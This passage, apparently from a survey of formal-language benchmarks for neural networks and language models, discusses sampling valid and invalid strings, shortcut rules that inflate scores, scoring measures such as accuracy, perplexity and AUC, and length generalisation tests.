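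For an automaton with |Q| states, |δ| transitions and a maximum length of N, this preparation takes O(|Q|³N² + |δ|N²) time. Preparing a separate machine for each length would take O(|Q|³N⁴ + |δ|N²), whose first term is 250,000 times larger at FLaRe's maximum length of 500. Drawing a string of length n then takes O(n log d) time, where d is the largest number of transitions out of any state.

If length is the only thing to control, filling in the table row by row takes even less computation, O(|δ|N), because every transition adds exactly one symbol. The full algorithm is useful for counting events that may not occur in every loop of the automaton. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use it to count how often strings pass through a chosen transition, so they can build training sets with an exact number of these events without changing the automaton's weights. They compared this with the usual method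 of varying the weights and recording how often the event occurred. The two methods led to different conclusions about how much data a network needs, and the trend reversed on a large set of randomly drawn automata.

Butoi and colleagues wrote a separate sampler for each language that isn't regular. The sampler for w#w chooses the length of w and then its bits. The sampler for binary addition divides the total length among the three numbers, draws two numbers whose sum fits in the space left for it, and fills any remaining space with zeros.

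### Equal odds at each state or for each string

*MLRegTest* (2023), a suite of 1,800 regular languages, uses uniform sampling instead, so every valid string of a given length is equally likely. The method restricts the automaton to strings of one length, counts the ways to complete a valid string after each transition, and chooses transitions in proportion to those counts. For example, eight binary strings of length 4 avoid the substring 11. Five start with 0 and three start with 1, so the program chooses 1 as the first symbol with probability 3/8.

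| Strings of length 4 without 11 | Uniform sampling | Equal odds at each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 12.5% | 4/55 (7.3%) |
| 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 12.5% each | 6/55 (10.9%) each |
| 0101, 1001, 1010 | 12.5% each | 9/55 (16.4%) each |

Equal odds favour strings that pass through states with few options. Every visit to B multiplies the probability by 1/2 instead of 1/3, so each 1 makes a string 1.5 times as likely. In long strings, about 28% of the symbols are 1s under uniform sampling and about 31% under equal odds, which at length 500 is roughly 138 and 155 1s respectively. A network trained on one kind of sample and tested on the other is therefore tested on a different distribution, even if the lengths match.

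Equal transition probabilities can distort the sample much more when they are applied after restricting the automaton to one length. *MLRegTest* used this procedure. One of its languages consists of the strings over 64 letters that contain aa. At any given point before the end, aa has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of appearing, but every string the restricted automaton generates must contain it. At length 20, most strings therefore get near the end without aa, where the only remaining transitions are those that produce it. In more than 99% of strings, aa first appears within the last three symbols, so a network could learn to check only those.

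FLaRe's method avoids this problem because it sets the probabilities before it fixes the length. Conditioning on the length then makes a string with an early aa almost as likely as one with a late aa. In this language, the probabilities of any two valid strings of length 20 differ by a factor of at most about 1.3.

Butoi and colleagues estimate that preparing for uniform sampling takes O(|Σ||Q|N(N − M) log(|Q|N)) time, where M is the minimum length and |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. This time grows almost in proportion to the number of states, while the time for their own method grows with the cube of that number, so uniform sampling scales better to large automata. Uniform sampling is also easier to describe in a report, because the tester only has to name the language and the lengths. Equal odds can still work better if uniform sampling would hardly ever produce the feature under test.

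### Languages with few strings at each length

More than 267 million binary strings of length 40 do not contain 11, so a tester can train a network on thousands of them and still have plenty of unseen ones at the same length. The language aⁿbⁿ has only one string at each even length, so once a¹⁷b¹⁷ is in the training set, there are no unseen valid strings of 34 symbols. This is why Lan and colleagues test only on strings longer than those in training. If training stops at a¹⁷b¹⁷, a test of 2,000 strings has to run up to a²⁰¹⁷b²⁰¹⁷.

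When a language has very few strings of each length, "unseen" and "longer" mean almost the same thing, so we can't tell from a failure on new strings whether novelty or length caused it. Butoi and colleagues had this problem with (01)ⁿ, the string 01 repeated any number of times. It has only 21 strings of up to 40 symbols, and their training and validation data included all of them, so they couldn't report a score on unseen short strings. Their longer test, with strings of up to 500 symbols, can contain at most 251 different valid strings.

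Richer languages can also have too few short strings. *MLRegTest* uses strings of at least 20 symbols because one of its languages has no invalid string shorter than 12. Its program removes the training strings from the automaton before sampling the test sets, which guarantees that every test string is unseen. Discarding training strings after sampling gives the same guarantee but wastes draws if the training data already contains much of the language.

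### Random strings, edited strings and the membership test

FLaRe generates candidate invalid strings in two ways, with equal probability. One is to make a random string by choosing a length and then each symbol uniformly. Such strings are easy to make but often look nothing like valid ones. The other is to take a valid string and make random edits to it. The number of edits is one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. Each edit inserts, replaces or deletes one symbol at a random position.

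Either kind of proposal can be valid. For example, replacing the last symbol of 0100 gives 0101, which also avoids 11. The program therefore tests every proposal for membership, discards the valid ones and tries again. For a regular language, a DFA can do this test by reading the string once, while other languages need their own checkers.

Discarding candidate negatives that turn out to be valid can upset the balance between random and edited strings. One of FLaRe's languages, Majority, consists of the binary strings with more 1s than 0s. Its sampler chooses the number of 1s uniformly from the counts that form a majority, so a valid string usually has many more 1s than it needs, and a few edits rarely make it invalid. Roughly half of the random strings are invalid, so they supply most of the remaining negatives. A tester who wants an even split has to choose between random and edited first,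 then generate strings of that kind until one is invalid.

Rejection sampling is impractical when almost every string is valid. For example, if a binary string is valid whenever it contains at least one 1, only one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 is invalid, and a program that proposes random strings needs about a million attempts to find it. Butoi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it doesn't affect any of their 18 languages.

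For regular languages, *MLRegTest* avoids the problem by drawing invalid strings directly. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a complete DFA gives a DFA for the *complement*, the set of all invalid strings, which the program samples the same way as the original. This doesn't always work for context-free languages, because their complements may not be context-free. A randomly drawn grammar may even generate every string, leaving no invalid ones, and no algorithm can detect this for every context-free grammar.

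### How far a string is from the language

An edited string can be closer to the language than the number of edits the program made. For example, deleting the first two symbols of 010101, which belongs to (01)ⁿ, leaves 0101, and changing the second 0 to a 1 then gives 0111. That took three edits, but 0111 is only one edit away from the valid string 0101. Butoi and colleagues therefore define the *edit distance* of a string from a language as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn it into any valid string.

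For a regular language, this distance is the length of the shortest path through a graph whose nodes each pair a position in the string with a state of the DFA. The path runs from the start of the string and the DFA's start state to any node where the string has ended and the DFA accepts. Reading a matching symbol moves forward in both the string and the DFA and adds 0 to the length, while an insertion, deletion or replacement adds 1.

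Butoi and colleagues used this measure to examine their best transformers on (01)ⁿ and on the language of two bracket types nested at most three deep. On a separate set of 50 invalid strings, the transformers had the most trouble with those one or two edits away from a valid string, even though training had included many such strings.

Fifty strings are a small sample, but *MLRegTest* reports a similar result for 21,600 trained networks. Its adversarial test sets consist of pairs of strings, one valid and one invalid, that are exactly one edit apart. The program draws these pairs by combining three machines: one for the language, one for its complement and one that relates every string to those one edit away.

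| Test strings | Random | Pairs one edit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 symbols, as in training | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31 to 50 symbols | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Switching to close pairs lowered average accuracy by about 16 points, while switching to longer strings lowered it by less than 6. But these networks had trained only on random valid and invalid strings, so the close pairs were also out of distribution, and that shift, rather than the difficulty of the pairs, may explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because Butoi and colleagues' transformers had trained on edited strings and still struggled with them.

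### What a shortcut can score

A *shortcut* is a simpler rule that gives the right answer on most of the test strings. For balanced brackets of one type, an obvious shortcut is to check that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, ignoring their order. This rule accepts `)(`, which closes a bracket before opening it.

There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets, of which 16,796 are balanced. Another 167,960 have ten brackets of each kind in an invalid order. The counting rule, which only checks that the two kinds are equal in number, accepts every valid string but also accepts these, which are about 16% of the 1,031,780 invalid strings. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on valid and on invalid strings, is about 92%, although it doesn't track nesting. The rule scores even higher on longer strings, about 98% at length 500, because longer random strings are less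 likely to have equal numbers of both brackets.

Close negatives don't necessarily help, because a single edit to a balanced string always makes the two bracket counts unequal, and the counting rule rejects the result. To detect a model that uses this rule, the tester needs invalid strings with equal counts. The tester can get them by shuffling the brackets of a valid string and discarding the result if it is still balanced, which happens one time in eleven at length 20. But many of these shuffled strings start with a closing bracket or end with an opening one, so a model can reject them by checking only the first and last brackets. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three rules at length 20.

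| Rule | Random invalid strings | One bracket flipped | Shuffled brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Opening bracket first, closing bracket last | 88% | 55% | 91% |
| Both of these | 98% | 100% | 91% |

At least one of the three rules does well on each kind of negative, so a high score on any one kind doesn't establish that a network tracks nesting. A harder set would contain only invalid strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, start with `(` and end with `)`, such as `())(()`.

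FLaRe's mixture of random and edited strings leaves similar gaps. For the language w#w, three rules that never compare the two halves still reject almost all long random strings, because those strings almost never contain exactly one #. Edited strings are harder to reject, because an edit adds a second # with a probability of only 5/18 and otherwise almost always leaves exactly one. The share of edited strings that pass each rule depends on these probabilities and the number of edits. Edited strings make up about half of the invalid strings, or a quarter of the test set.

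| Rule for w#w | Edited strings wrongly accepted | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one # | 57% | 86% |
| Exactly one #, odd total length | 20% | 95% |
| Exactly one #, in the middle | 14% | 96% |

On this language, the best transformer that Butoi and colleagues trained scored 86%, and the best simple RNN and the best LSTM both scored 95%. The first two rules reach the same scores, and a finite automaton can apply either one. The networks may not have learned these rules, but their scores are no evidence that they compared the halves. An error analysis for binary addition supports this reading, because the RNN and the LSTM misclassified only invalid strings that had the right format and the wrong sum.

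Exchanging a 0 and a 1 within the same half is a safer way to close the gap than flipping a single bit, since it preserves the length, the position of the marker and the number of 1s in each half. With a single flip, all three rules would accept every invalid string and fall to 50%, but a two-state DFA could separate valid from invalid strings perfectly, because w#w always contains an even number of 1s and flipping one bit makes the number odd.

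### Invalid strings made by hand

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation on the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Someya, Yoshida and Oseki, 2024) uses exchanges of this kind. Its four languages imitate patterns in natural languages, with N for a noun phrase and V for a verb phrase. In two of them, each noun phrase has to match a verb phrase of the same type. Each invalid string differs from a valid partner in a way that breaks the rule under test.

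| Pattern | Valid string | Change | Invalid string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives before a noun | Adj Adj Adj N | Replace some adjectives with nouns | Adj N Adj N |
| Equal numbers of N and V | N N V V | Add or remove one phrase | N N V |
| Nested pairs | N₁ N₂ V₂ V₁ | Exchange two N's or two V's | N₁ N₂ V₁ V₂ |
| Crossed pairs | N₁ N₂ V₁ V₂ | Exchange two N's or two V's | N₁ N₂ V₂ V₁ |

For the nested and crossed pairs, the invalid string has exactly the same words as its valid partner, so a model cannot tell them apart by length or word frequency. The tester has to exchange phrases of different types, because exchanging two of the same type leaves the string valid.

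This approach gives a clearer diagnosis than random edits. If a model can't tell N₁ N₂ V₂ V₁ from N₁ N₂ V₁ V₂, it hasn't learned which phrases belong together. But someone has to design the changes for each language, and the changes test only the mistakes that the designer thought of. Swapping two verbs, for example, can't reveal that a model ignores the number of verbs. FLaRe's edits need no such design and cover a wider range of mistakes, but they produce few examples of any particular one. The two approaches complement each other if the tester reports accuracy separately for each kind of negative, because an average could hide a complete failure on the few strings that test the rule.

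### Lengths and symbol frequencies as clues

Differences between the valid and invalid strings across the whole set can also give answers away. In FLaRe, random proposals can have any length, but every valid string of w#w has an odd length. A network can therefore reject about half of the proposals by checking only whether the length is odd. Drawing the random strings only at lengths where valid strings exist removes this clue.

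RELIC's negatives are easier still. Petty and colleagues choose each symbol independently and discard any string that the grammar generates. The remaining strings contain neighbouring symbols that may never occur together in a valid string, so a model can reject many of them from pairs or short runs alone. They point out that labelled examples in the prompt would let a model exploit such differences without following the grammar, and they intend RELIC as a test without examples. Leaving out examples removes the easiest way to learn the differences, but a model can still work out from the rules that one symbol never follows another. This takes some reasoning about the grammar, though much less than constructing a full derivation.

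The lengths of valid and invalid strings in RELIC don't match either. The target for each grammar is ten valid and ten invalid strings at every length from 1 to 50, but some grammars can't generate enough valid strings at some lengths. Most grammars reach more than 90% of the target of 1,000 strings. Petty and colleagues give valid and invalid strings equal weight in their analysis, so a model gains nothing by always answering "no".

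This weighting alone doesn't remove length as a clue. Suppose a grammar generates strings of up to 25 symbols and the invalid strings are spread evenly from 1 to 50. A model that accepts every string of up to 25 symbols and rejects the rest would get every valid string and half of the invalid ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. To prevent this, the tester can use only lengths that have both kinds of string and balance the two kinds at each length. The clue matters most for networks trained on such data. A model given only the grammar and one string isn't shown which lengths have more valid strings, although a general tendency to reject long strings could still help or hurt its score.

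Easy negatives tend to raise scores, so they weaken a claim of success more than a claim of failure. The best of the eight models that Petty and colleagues tested in spring 2025 reached only about 70% on RELIC, a poor result even with easy negatives. Their program can also make invalid strings by minimally editing valid ones. They left these out of their reported results because the models already did badly on the easier kind, but recommend them for testing more advanced models.

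## Scoring what the model does with the strings

A network's output is a list of numbers or a string, and the tester has to turn it into a score. The same network can pass under one measure and fail under another. As with invalid strings, the tester can check any measure by calculating what a shortcut would score.

### Accepting and rejecting

In recognition, the network reads a whole string w and estimates the probability that w belongs to the language L. Butoi and colleagues calculate this as

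p(w ∈ L) = σ(v · hₙ + b)

Here hₙ is the network's last hidden vector, v and b are learned in training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The network accepts w if the result is at least 1/2, and accuracy is the share of test strings it classifies correctly.

Guessing scores 50% when half of the strings are valid, but simple rules can score much higher, as they do on w#w. In another of FLaRe's languages, Cycle Navigation, each string lists moves on a ring of five positions (left, right or stay) and ends with the final position, as in `>>=<>2`. The best transformer, simple RNN and LSTM each scored 93%, and all three struggled with strings that had the right format but the wrong final digit. Given FLaRe's edit probabilities, such strings make up about 15% of the invalid strings, or 7% of the test, so a rule that checks only the format also scores about 93%.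 Butoi and colleagues tried larger models, more training data and more near-miss strings, but none of these solved the problem.

### Marking every symbol that could come next

In next-symbol prediction, the right answer after a prefix u is a set:

NEXT(u) = {a : some string in L begins with ua}, plus the end marker if u is itself in L

*Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) defines a strict score for this task. A valid string of N symbols has N + 1 prefixes, including the empty one. At each prefix, the network predicts whether each symbol of the alphabet Σ can come next and whether the string can end there. The string counts as correct only if all (|Σ| + 1)(N + 1) yes-or-no predictions are right. A binary string of 40 symbols requires 123 predictions, so guessing almost never succeeds.

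This test uses only valid strings, but a network with perfect labels on all of them could also recognise the language. Every invalid string either contains a symbol that cannot follow the ones before it or ends where it is not allowed to. Up to the first such error, the string matches the beginning of some valid string, so correct labels would reveal the error.

Averaging accuracy over all the labels inflates the score. In the language of binary strings with an even number of 1s, either symbol can follow any prefix, so only the label for stopping requires counting the 1s. A network that always allows both symbols and guesses at random whether the string can stop gets 83% of the labels right.

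Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a more extreme case. They take any language of binary strings of a fixed length, say 40, and define a new language whose strings are one symbol longer. A longer string is valid if it ends in 1 or if its first 40 symbols belong to the original language. If every test string ends in 1, then 125 of its 126 labels are the same for every string. The remaining label, whether the last symbol could have been 0, depends on whether the first 40 symbols belong to the original language. A rule that uses only the position in the string gets at least 99.2% of the labels right. Under the strict score, it does only as well as giving the same answer for every string when asked whether its first 40 symbols belong to the original language.

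Bhattamishra and colleagues use this construction to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every DFA from the extra labels, just as none can from plain yes-or-no answers. The labels do make some languages easy to learn, though. If a language only fixes the symbols at certain positions, one valid string with its labels is enough to identify every fixed position and its symbol.

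Language models output probabilities, so the tester needs a threshold to turn them into a set of possible next symbols. Lan and colleagues use *categorical accuracy*, the share of steps at which the network gives every possible next symbol a probability above ε and every impossible one at most ε. With their ε of 0.005, even a perfect model fails wherever a valid symbol has a true probability of 0.005 or less, and no model can pass a step with 200 or more valid symbols. If ε were zero, a model would fail every step that has an impossible symbol, because softmax, the usual last step of a language model, gives every symbol a probability above zero.

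### Predictable steps and the error margin

Some languages have stretches where only one symbol can come next. In aⁿbⁿ, everything after the first b is predictable. Lan and colleagues define *deterministic accuracy* for such languages:

deterministic accuracy = predictable steps on which the right symbol gets most of the probability ÷ all predictable steps

A benchmark may allow a small error margin because a good network may deviate slightly from perfect accuracy, but this margin can let a useless model pass. After the first b, aⁿbⁿ has n predictable steps: n − 1 more b's and the end marker. A model that always predicts b gets only the end marker wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/n.

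| n | Accuracy of a model that always predicts b | Passes with a 0.5% margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | No |
| 100 | 99% | No |
| 200 | 99.5% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | Yes |

This model has not learned to compare the number of a's with the number of b's, yet the test becomes easier to pass as the strings get longer, when it should become harder. The model can pass because the margin allows an error at the end marker, the only predictable step that requires the count.

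A model that always predicts b still fails on the test's shorter strings if it has to reach 99.5% on each string separately. Lan and colleagues define acceptance string by string, but they describe the threshold in their experiments as 99.5% of all deterministic steps. If the tester pools the steps, the short strings hardly affect the result. Over all the strings from n = 21 to n = 10,020, the model makes 10,000 errors in about 50 million steps, an accuracy of 99.98%. When Lan and colleagues removed the 0.5% margin, three of the four types of network that had passed on aⁿbⁿ lost most or all of their score.

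A tester can tolerate small numerical errors and still require every end marker to be right. Even then, the measure doesn't score predictions during the a's, where the network should allow either a or b next. It also can't be used for Dyck languages, because a new bracket can open at any step.

### Accuracy per symbol and per string

For transduction, Delétang and colleagues compare the network's output with the right answer y symbol by symbol:

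A(x, y) = (1/|y|) × number of positions where the most probable symbol is the right one

"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" averages per-symbol accuracy over test strings of 41 to 500 symbols and counts 90% as successful generalisation. But if errors are independent, a network with 99% accuracy per symbol gets only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7% of 500-symbol outputs completely right. Getting half of them right would take 99.86% accuracy per symbol.

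Errors are rarely independent, so the true share of fully correct strings could be much higher or lower. A network with 99% accuracy per symbol might get 99 outputs in 100 perfect and every symbol of the last one wrong, or it might make five errors in every output and never complete the task. Reporting the share of fully correct strings as well would distinguish these cases.

The 90% threshold also means different things for different tasks. In about half of their 15 tasks, the answer is a single symbol, so 90% per symbol means that 90% of the answers are right. In Bucket Sort, which requires sorting a string over five symbols, the best transformer passed with 91.9%. If the test strings are uniformly random, a rule that uses only the length n and outputs n/5 copies of each symbol in order makes errors only near the four boundaries between symbols. Its expected error is about 1.42/√n, which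 gives an accuracy of 86% at length 100, 93% at length 400 and about 90% on average over the tested lengths. The transformer therefore scored only slightly higher than this rule, although chance is 20%. The LSTM's 99.3% is much stronger evidence of counting.

### Cross-entropy loss

Language models train to minimise *cross-entropy loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each symbol that does come next. For a string of n symbols followed by an end marker, it is

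loss(w) = −(1/(n + 1)) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over all n + 1 steps. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that predicts every symbol with certainty has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Averaging can hide a decisive error here too. Suppose a model predicts every b in a¹⁰⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰⁰ with near certainty but gives the end marker a probability of only 0.001. That mistake adds log 1000 = 6.9 to the total loss, but only 0.0069 to the average over the 1,000 predictable steps. The perplexity on those steps is 1.007, which is almost perfect, even though the model would continue with another b where the string should end.

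*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a wide class of transformers. If such a model copies a long enough string correctly and with high confidence, there must be another string that it copies wrongly, with log-perplexity approaching zero as the length grows. In experiments on parity, the paper also compares many checkpoints from one model's training and finds that shifts in the data distribution were a key reason why selecting by perplexity favoured the wrong model.

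The best possible loss also depends on how the tester draws the strings. Delétang and colleagues give the example of palindromes over a and b. If every string has two symbols, an a must be followed by another a, but if every string has three, the second symbol is equally likely to be a or b. A model trained on one length has no way to learn the probabilities for another, even if it has learned the palindrome rule perfectly. A higher loss on longer strings may therefore come from the change in length rather than a failure to learn the rule.

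### Recognition, transformation and prediction

Delétang and colleagues test transformations but argue that the Chomsky hierarchy still applies, because the machines at each level have the same kind of memory (none, a stack or a tape) whether they accept strings or produce them.

That is true of machines that read the input once from left to right, but not of all machines. A finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input still recognises only regular languages. If it can also write output, it can reverse a string by moving to the end and copying the symbols on the way back, and it can duplicate a string by reading it twice. Neither task then needs a stack or a tape. The level of a transformation therefore depends on how a machine reads its input, and the transformers in this experiment could attend to all of it at once. This supports the objection by Butoi and colleagues that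 success at transforming strings doesn't place a network on Chomsky's hierarchy.

In practice, too, an architecture can be better at one of the two abilities than the other. In Delétang and colleagues' version of Cycle Navigation, the network outputs the final position, and the best RNN and LSTM did this perfectly. In the recognition version, a network must check the format and whether a given digit is right, and the same two architectures scored at most 93%. Both versions are regular. Butoi and colleagues found a different ranking of architectures on tasks including reversal, binary addition, multiplication, square roots, sorting and separating odd from even positions.

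Not all of these differences come from the change of task. In both studies, Even Pairs tested recognition, since the model had to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a binary string starts and ends with the same symbol. Delétang and colleagues' best simple RNN and best LSTM both scored 100%, and their best transformer scored 96.4%. In Butoi and colleagues' most comparable experiment, the transformers averaged 99%, the LSTMs 83% and the simple RNNs 60%. The different ranking must come from other choices, such as reporting the best run or an average, the training data and the number of layers. Measuring the effect of the task would require an experiment that changes only the task.

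Predicting the exact set of valid next symbols at every step would amount to recognising the language, but achieving a low average loss doesn't. Butoi and colleagues added prediction tasks to the training of their recognisers. Next-symbol prediction was crucial for the simple RNN on Even Pairs, but language modelling lowered the LSTM's accuracy on parity, and training on recognition alone was most often the best choice. Claims about the Chomsky hierarchy should therefore rest on recognition, and results on reversal should be reported only as results on that task.

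### Scoring strings that the model writes

When a model writes its own strings, the simplest measure is *validity*, the share of its outputs that belong to the language. A program can check each output, so many different answers can count as right. But if the model is asked for any valid string, it can answer `ab` or `()` every time and score 100%. If the prompt contains examples, it can also copy one of them.

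A prefix makes the task harder, because the completion has to fit it. After `([[`, a balanced string must at some point close two square brackets and then the round one. If the completion can have only three symbols, `]])` is the only right answer. A required length also makes the task harder, because the model can't always answer `()`, and for aⁿbⁿ only one string is valid.

Gupta and colleagues test generation by asking the model to complete a prefix of a string from one of their random three-state automata. The prompt contains 30 valid ten-symbol strings and a five-symbol prefix that none of them starts with. The model must add one to five symbols, and any completion counts as correct if the automaton accepts the whole string.

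A model can complete a new prefix correctly without reading it. Random five-symbol completions scored 53.3%, but a rule that ignored the prefix and always added an ending common among the examples scored 84.7%. Many small automata have a short run of symbols that leads to an accepting state from any state. If every string that ends in a is valid, adding an a always works. Testers can discard such automata or report the rule's score next to the model's. A score of 85% is poor on this test, since trying all the automata that fit the examples reaches 100%.

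The score also depends on how unusable answers are treated. Gupta and colleagues leave out answers that their program can't parse, so a model with 25 correct answers, one wrong and four unparseable scores 96%, whereas counting all 30 would give 83%. They report no score if at least a quarter of the answers are unusable. Below that limit, a model can still score higher if its answers to the hardest questions are unusable, so the share of unusable answers should appear next to the score.

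Validity also doesn't measure which valid strings a model fails to produce. A model that writes only `ab` has perfect validity and almost no coverage of aⁿbⁿ. Asking for many different strings helps, but a model can repeat one pattern at different lengths, such as `()`, `()()` and `()()()`. Fixing the length makes this harder. A model that only joins the blocks `()` and `(())` can write just 89 of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, so it would fail a request for 100 different strings of that length. Cross-entropy loss does reflect such omissions, because it penalises a model heavily for giving a valid string almost no probability.

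### Ranking valid strings above invalid ones

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wanted a score that would allow fair comparisons between models, and between fine-tuning and in-context learning. They distinguish two tests. The *generative test* measures the average loss on unseen valid strings. Its results are hard to compare because models differ in vocabulary and pretraining, and because a fine-tuned model sees the test string alone while in-context learning puts other strings before it. A lower loss also may not mean that a model has learned the grammar better. As their models saw more examples, the loss fell both on valid strings and on invalid strings that resembled them.

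The *discriminative test* checks whether a model gives valid strings a lower loss than invalid ones. Its score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, and three invalid ones have losses of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5. Adding the same amount to every loss leaves the AUC unchanged, so a uniform difference in loss between two models doesn't affect the comparison. *A Formal Language Benchmark for LLMs* (Ghosh, Gummadi and Terzi) proposes the same pair of tests for a general benchmark.

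The 2026 experiments used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier and none trained to follow instructions. The six languages were built from two grammars with three alphabets each. Each model saw between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in fine-tuning for up to 50 passes or in a prompt that contained the strings and separators but no instructions. The test used 1,024 new valid strings and invalid ones made by a single random edit.

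| Model family | Average AUC after fine-tuning on 1 to 1,024 strings | AUC with up to 32 strings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The columns cover different amounts of data, so they can be used to compare the families but not the two ways of learning. With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied much more, and larger or newer models were not always better. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the 12-billion one, and Llama 2 beat Llama 3.

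With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models, although three models of about 7 billion parameters did nearly as well with prompts alone. Changing the symbols affected the results more than changing the grammar, especially for in-context learning, which did worst with symbols the model had rarely seen in pretraining. The AUC therefore doesn't remove every effect of pretraining. For example, the first grammar's digits form familiar runs such as 123 and 987.

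Ghosh and colleagues also compared the model's losses on the same strings under the two ways of learning. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two ways of learning have similar inductive biases at first, but that these biases diverge as the model learns the language better.

To test generalisation outside the training language, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the resulting languages without further training. Fine-tuning and in-context learning now did about equally well, and did well only on the language with a single changed rule. But this is a strange test of generalisation, because that change turns 123 into 132, and fewer than 2% of the new language's strings belong to the training language. A model that had learned the training language perfectly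 would reject the rest. A high AUC here shows that the two languages are similar enough for the old patterns to help, and a low AUC doesn't show that the model learned poorly. Ghosh and colleagues recommend in-context learning for such cases because it leaves the model's weights and general abilities intact, but it did not score higher in this experiment.

### What a ranking leaves untested

The discriminative test depends on its invalid strings as much as recognition does. In the first grammar, every string is a sequence of chunks drawn from a set of six: 31, 123, 65, 645, 87 and 987. Higher rules determine the order of the chunks. A single edit that turns 87 into 987 or 65 into 645, or the reverse, leaves the string valid. Every other single edit produces a string that no longer divides into these chunks. An eight-state DFA that encodes none of the higher rules can therefore reject every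 invalid string in the test.

An AUC above 0.99 on this language is thus evidence that a model has learned the chunks, but not their order. Testing the order requires swapping whole chunks and keeping the strings that the parser rejects. The second grammar is somewhat better here because it requires two distant symbols to match, but a random edit seldom hits either one. No rule in either grammar can lead back to itself, so both languages are finite (the first has at most about 34 billion strings) and therefore regular, though Ghosh and colleagues describe them as context-free and note that other classes need separate study.

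Even a perfect ranking doesn't mean that a model can write valid strings. A 50-symbol string in the first language has 400 neighbours that differ from it in one symbol, all invalid. Suppose a model gives each neighbour half the probability of the valid string. It ranks the valid string first, but the neighbours together are 200 times as probable. If the model wrote only the valid string and its neighbours, about one in 201 of the strings it wrote would be valid. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion for future work, under which a model has learned a string only if it assigns that string a lower loss than every invalid neighbour. The model in this example would meet that criterion, so the tester also needs to sample strings from the model and check their validity.

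To accept or reject a single string based on its loss, the tester must choose a cut-off, and finding a good one takes labelled strings. A cut-off that works at 50 symbols may fail at 500, because the average loss can change with length even when the model follows the rule equally well. AUC measures only how well the strings are ranked, so an AUC of 0.99 is not equivalent to a recognition accuracy of 99%, which also depends on the cut-off.

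## Training on short strings and testing on long ones

In the standard test of an architecture, researchers train a network from scratch on short strings and then score it on much longer ones. Length is a convenient way to make the test strings differ from the training strings because a grammar or automaton works the same way at any length. A two-state DFA for parity applies the same rules to the 500th symbol as to the fifth. A network that has only stored its training strings, or has learned a trick tied to particular positions, has learned nothing that applies so far into a string.

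### Many rules fit the same short strings

A high score on long strings is good evidence that a network has learned the rule, provided that no shortcut scores as well. A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a network trains on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols. The rule "count the 1s in the first 40 positions and ignore the rest" gives the right answer for every training string, as does the same rule with any higher limit. On random strings of 500 symbols, the rule with a limit of 40 is right only half the time. If the network learned that rule, its inductive bias would have led it to a rule the tester didn't intend, but other settings of its weights might still compute parity.

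A known limit on the complexity of the rule would remove the ambiguity. If two DFAs with at most n states each agree on every string of up to 2n − 2 symbols, they accept the same language. Correct labels for all binary strings of up to 40 symbols would therefore identify any language that needs at most 21 states, as long as the learner was given that limit. A neural network has no such limit built in, and a training set of 10,000 strings covers very little of the 2.2 trillion binary strings of up to 40 symbols.

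### Nesting depth and held-out combinations

Longer strings of brackets also tend to nest more deeply, so a network may fail on them because of the distance between matching brackets or because of the number of brackets it has to remember. To test memory alone, the tester can keep the lengths the same and increase the depth, for example from four levels in training to eight in the test. Butoi and colleagues' Dyck-(2,3) language has two bracket types and at most three levels of nesting, so its long strings test distance without requiring more memory.

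A depth test is as ambiguous as a length test. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) defines the bounded Dyck languages by D₁ = (ab)\* and Dₖ₊₁ = (aDₖb)\*, where a opens a bracket, b closes it and the star allows any number of repeats. A network trained only on strings from D₄ has no evidence that a fifth level of nesting is allowed.

The tester can also hold out a combination of rules. The training strings might include every nesting of round and square brackets except square directly inside round, which the test then includes, as in `([])`. The length, depth and symbols of this string all occur in training, so a failure suggests that the new combination is the problem. Here too, the training strings also fit a grammar that bans the held-out combination, and a network could reasonably learn that grammar instead.

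### Fifteen tasks from 2022

The best-known length test is by Delétang and colleagues. They trained each network on up to a million batches of 128 new strings, with lengths drawn evenly from 1 to 40, and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500. They tested simple RNNs, LSTMs, transformers, a Stack-RNN and a Tape-RNN. The last two are simple RNNs with a trainable stack or tape. The table gives the best score in percent for seven of the 15 tasks. Random guessing scores 20% on Cycle Navigation and Bucket Sort and 50% on the others.

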